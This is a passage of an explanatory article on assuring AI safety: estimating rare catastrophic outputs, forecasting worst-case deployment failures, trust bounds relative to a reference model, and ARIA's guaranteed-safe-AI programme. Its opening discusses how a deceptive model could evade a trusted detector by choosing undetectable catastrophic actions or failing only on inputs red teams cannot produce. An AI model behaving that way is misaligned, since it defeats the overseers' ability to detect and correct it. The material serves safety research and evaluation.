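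The plan also needs the detector C, which no one knows how to build. A weaker but trusted AI system could examine each proposed action, with more time and permission to question the stronger model. If it has even a small chance of recognising each catastrophic action, a deceptive model would still stand out. But a capable model might choose catastrophic actions that the detector can never recognise, so the estimated probability could be zero. False alarms can also outnumber a deceptive model's mistakes and make a harmless model look equally dangerous.

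The choice of D also limits the estimate. A deceptive model might fail only on an input that the red team can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that no one has solved yet but someone may solve later. Even a perfect estimate over the red team's inputs would miss this failure.

### Tests on small language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested the idea on a problem with a known answer. They asked how often a small language model would rate a particular token as the most likely to come next, given random inputs from a specified distribution. They found the true frequencies by running models with one, two and four layers on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) inputs per distribution. The estimation methods had to come close to these frequencies with far less computation.

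One approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the rare event common, then weights each draw to correct for the change. Suppose the event has a probability of one in a million, and the altered distribution raises this to 10%. In 1,000 draws it occurs about 100 times, and if each occurrence has a weight of 1/100,000, the estimate is close to the true value. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million draws to produce as many occurrences.

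The other approach extrapolates from the network's activations on ordinary inputs. One version splits each activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. Recombining the parts from different inputs turns 1,000 observed activations into a million artificial ones, some of which may produce the target. This assumes the two parts are independent. In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling.

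In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found a less clear ranking on the same benchmark. Importance sampling often found no input that triggered the rarest tokens, so its estimate was zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted all the estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in a real application.

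Parulekar and Liu also tried multilevel splitting. Their method starts with a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats with a stricter threshold. If half the population survives each round, an event reached after 20 rounds has an estimated probability of 2^−20, or about one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method was the most accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with extrapolation on the two-layer model.

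When underestimates counted much more heavily than overestimates, extrapolation did better because it tended to guess too high. A safety audit might prefer overestimates, but the method isn't guaranteed to produce them on other models. Multilevel splitting can also fail without warning. It samples from a fitted distribution of activations, and some of its estimates were far too low where the tails of that distribution were wrong.

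These tests concern a single token from models with at most four layers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* estimates how often a model would give a harmful full answer if sampled repeatedly on a given query. It samples from deliberately unsafe versions of the model, which make such answers common, then corrects for the change. According to *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, this needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. The estimate applies only to the query tested, so an untested prompt could still be far more dangerous.

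The Alignment Research Center has since narrowed its goal. Its *Competing with sampling* explains that in 2025 the center concentrated on outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. The summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* gives the underlying conjecture that a method using a network's structure should be able to estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. The team moved to simpler networks with random weights. Parulekar and Liu describe 2026 results in which methods that use the network's structure beat sampling on wide random networks, including for rare events. This is progress on the mathematics, but as the center warned earlier, treating a trained network as a random one would give a terrible estimate of its catastrophe risk.

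### Forecasting the worst failure in deployment

A developer may test a model on a million prompts and then deploy it on ten billion. If one prompt in a hundred million causes a severe failure, the test will probably contain none, and deployment will contain about a hundred. Jones and colleagues (2025) proposed forecasting such failures by applying extreme value theory to near misses, and *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) studies this method.

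Each test prompt gets a continuous risk score instead of a pass or fail. If p is the probability that the model responds harmfully, the score is

ψ = −log(−log p).

The forecast assumes that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction of prompts above a score falls linearly as the score rises. Extending this line predicts the scores of rarer prompts. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a failure probability p above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability above 1%. −log p then falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. If the line continues, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time prompts become ten times rarer. After four more tenfold steps, it is 4.6/1.5⁴, or about 0.91. One prompt in ten million would then have a failure probability above 40%, although no prompt in a test of 1,000 came close to that.

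However, the line can bend, and deployment can include a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum checked the method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and counted a response as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

Schwarzer and Niekum changed the model itself, because a better forecasting formula can't solve this problem if common prompts carry little information about rare ones. At each training step, their method randomly splits a set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. It fits the line to the highest test scores and measures how far the highest deployment scores are from it. Gradient descent then adjusts the model to reduce the squared error, with a penalty for changing its ordinary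 behaviour.

Training on this objective alone can make a model more dangerous, because when the forecast is too high, raising the worst deployment scores reduces the forecast error. Schwarzer and Niekum saw this in a game where the model must keep a password secret. In a version with a fixed split and no safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore blocks any part of the gradient that would raise a risk score.

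They compared this with training the model directly for lower risk, and with correcting the forecast without changing the model. They also tried a gridworld, where an agent must reach a goal on a grid while avoiding traps. In both tasks, the most dangerous cases were usually absent from the small test set. The table shows the factor by which each approach reduced the squared forecast error on new cases.

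| Approach | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the forecast only | below 6 | 6 |
| Train for lower risk | below 6 | 15 |
| Train for lower risk, then correct the forecast | below 6 | 26 |
| Train for accurate forecasts | about 60 | 14 |
| Train for accurate forecasts, then correct them | about 75 | 52 |

In the password game, both kinds of training also lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. That figure covers only the first token of the reply, so Schwarzer and Niekum checked longer replies from larger models in a harder version of the game. The original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 sampled replies, and neither trained model leaked it. Even if these samples were independent, the 3/n rule would show only that the leak rate is below about 0.04%.

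For the toxic prompts, they used a gentler version of the method, which tries to straighten the tail while changing the model as little as possible. They trained a 600-million-parameter model and tested it on 40 held-out sets of prompts across five training runs. The method used 250 prompts from each set to forecast the worst score among the other 2,050. The forecast improved for 33 of the 40 sets, and the total squared error fell by a factor of 3.2. The real prompts are a harder test than the constructed tasks, and the gain was correspondingly smaller.

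Even an excellent forecast does not bound the worst case. The training loss penalises forecasts that are too high as much as those that are too low, so the true worst case can be higher or lower than the forecast. A developer can add a safety margin, but its size has to be based on past errors on similar prompts, which may be a poor guide if the kind of prompt changes. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions of risk scores can be almost identical by standard measures and still have arbitrarily different worst cases once deployment is large enough. Training on samples from the deployment distribution helped with one such change of prompts in the password game, but this requires knowing what deployment will look like.

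### Limits relative to a trusted model

A developer who already trusts one model may only need to know that a new one stays close to it. *Reference-Tail Trust* (Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez, 2026) certifies this for each prediction separately, whereas TAILOR's certificate covers an average over workloads.

Their method keeps the trusted network frozen and adds learned changes to its internal state. For each change, a program bounds the worst effect on the output after the remaining layers of the trusted network have processed it. A separate checker recomputes the bounds for the calculation that actually took place. If they hold, the system releases the new prediction, and otherwise it falls back on the trusted network's own. For every class that the network can predict, the result satisfies

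p_new ≥ e^(−H)·p_ref,

where p_ref is the trusted network's probability and H is a budget set by the developer. With H = 0.1, a class that had a probability of 80% keeps at least 72%. This holds for every input, however bad the proposed change, provided that the program's bounds are valid. Whichever class is correct, the loss −log p rises by at most H.

The main test used a network that classifies scientific papers using their citation links. The learned changes lowered the loss by 0.0065 on average, equivalent to raising the probability of the correct class by about 0.65%. Each run took 1.42 times as long as the trusted network alone. A statistical test showed, with 95% confidence, that the loss rose by more than 0.002 in at most 0.95% of runs. Most of the experiments used networks that process graphs, like this one, so they don't show that the bounds would be tight enough for a large language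 model.

The guarantee is also poorly suited to rare severe failures. All the other classes keep at least e^(−H) of their probability, so a single class can rise to at most

1 − e^(−H)·(1 − p_ref).

With H = 0.1, the probability of a dangerous class could rise from one in a million to 9.5%. Keeping it below two in a million would require an H of about 0.000001, which would rule out almost any useful change. The trusted network's mistakes also persist. With H = 0.1, a wrong class that had a probability of 80% would keep at least 72%.

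Keeping rare outputs rare requires a ceiling proportional to the reference probability. A simple rejection rule provides one. Let R be a small language model trained only on acceptable text, and let R(y) be the probability it gives an answer y without seeing the prompt. A large model with probabilities L draws an answer, and the system releases it only if

L(y | prompt) ≤ c·R(y),

where c is a constant. An answer that fails this test never gets out, and one that passes had a probability of at most c·R(y) in the first place. The chance of releasing y is therefore at most c·R(y) for any prompt, even one written by an attacker. If the system makes up to T attempts before refusing to answer, the limit is T times as high.

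The bound is useful only if the total probability of harmful answers under R is tiny. Suppose that seeing the prompt doubles the probability of each token in an ordinary answer. A 50-token answer is then 2^50 (about 10^15) times as likely under L as under R, and c must be at least that large to let it through. For the bound to limit the chance of any harmful answer to one in a billion, the total probability of harmful answers under R must be below 10^−24. A single long text can easily be that improbable, but there are a huge number of harmful texts, and testing could never confirm that their total probability is so small.

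R also has to model ordinary text well, because otherwise c must be even larger or the system will reject useful answers. Since R doesn't take the prompt as input, it can't detect an answer that is harmful only in context. For example, "Yes, go ahead" is acceptable in most conversations but disastrous in a few. This kind of ceiling therefore suits a system with a narrow subject, such as a tax helpline, better than an agent whose ordinary actions can cause harm in the wrong circumstances.

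### Guaranteed safe AI

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI want to prove limits on what a system does to its surroundings. This requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the surroundings can respond, and a specification, which defines acceptable outcomes. A proof certificate shows that the system meets the specification in every case the world model allows. The tank is a small example. Its world model is the equation for the water level with its range for b, its specification is a limit on how far the level may stray, and its proof certificate is the Lyapunov function V.

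*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) is the founding plan of a programme to extend this to advanced AI systems, run by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). AI systems would help experts write the world model and the specification, and would then search for a proof that the chance of an unsafe outcome stays below some threshold. A "gatekeeper" would let an AI agent act only within the proved limits. The proof would cover an infinite family of starting conditions, whereas ordinary safety tests sample a finite set of prompts.

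The AI systems that write the proofs need not be trustworthy, because a small, formally verified program can check each certificate. People would still have to judge whether the world model and the specification are right.

### The current state of ARIA's programme

The programme has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, of which £18 million was set aside for machine learning, including work to train AI systems whose behaviour could be verified. ARIA stopped the machine learning part in November 2025, before selecting a team. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and that many of the necessary skills would therefore probably arrive without the programme's help.

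Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's revised plan as of May 2026. The £18 million now goes to open-source tools that should let large numbers of AI agents write mathematical models and proofs. ARIA has committed all the money for tools but still has some to allocate for applications. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann has taken over as its director, and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser.

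The revised plan also has a different aim. Dalrymple had hoped for an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. Ammann considers timely agreement on this less likely and wants to make society more resilient instead, for example by having AI agents produce software with proofs of correctness. Such a proof limits what the software can do, whichever AI system wrote it, but not what that system does elsewhere.

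Software is a sensible place to start because its behaviour is easier to define than that of a person or an economy. Ammann points to an earlier American programme in which formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on a real helicopter. The work needed for such proofs has historically grown quickly with the size of the system, and ARIA is betting that AI can reduce that work.

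### Objections to the world model and the specification

The most basic objection is that a proof covers only what the world model includes. An actuator 6% stronger than the model assumed was enough to destabilise the optimal controller for Doyle's plant, which has only two state variables. A proof about an agent that sends emails would require a model of how recipients might react.

Proponents reply that the model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen. It can allow a wide range of behaviour and leave some probabilities unspecified, much as the tank's model leaves b open. Ammann also proposes monitoring the system in operation to check whether observations still fit the model. Both measures help, but a model that allows more behaviour leaves fewer actions the system can prove safe, and a monitor may react too late.

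Dalrymple's plan therefore focused on limited tasks such as balancing a power grid, managing a supply chain or planning a clinical trial. Engineers already have useful models in some of these fields. A proof about how an AI system controls the power grid would not cover the same system when it advises the public.

Critics also doubt that anyone can formally define safety in the real world. A faulty specification is dangerous because a system can satisfy it perfectly and still behave badly. For example, a sender that never changes its window satisfies the delay rules for internet traffic. An AI agent's specification could lack a condition that no one thought of.

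Dalrymple's answer was to build tools that experts could use to write and refine specifications for their own field. For instance, a specification could limit how much an action raises the probability of a defined harm compared with doing nothing. Ammann adds methods for finding hidden assumptions and for letting the people affected decide which risks are acceptable. She acknowledges that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, so people must examine these with particular care. This is more manageable than inspecting billions of weights, but a proof checker cannot do it for them.

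A further objection is that verified systems would perform too poorly to compete. Dalrymple planned to answer it by demonstrating a learned controller, with proven safety limits, that outperformed uncertified alternatives on a complex system, but ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work that included this demonstration. The revised programme may still fund verified controllers for physical systems once its tools are ready. Ammann lists how quickly the programme can move beyond cybersecurity as one of its open questions.
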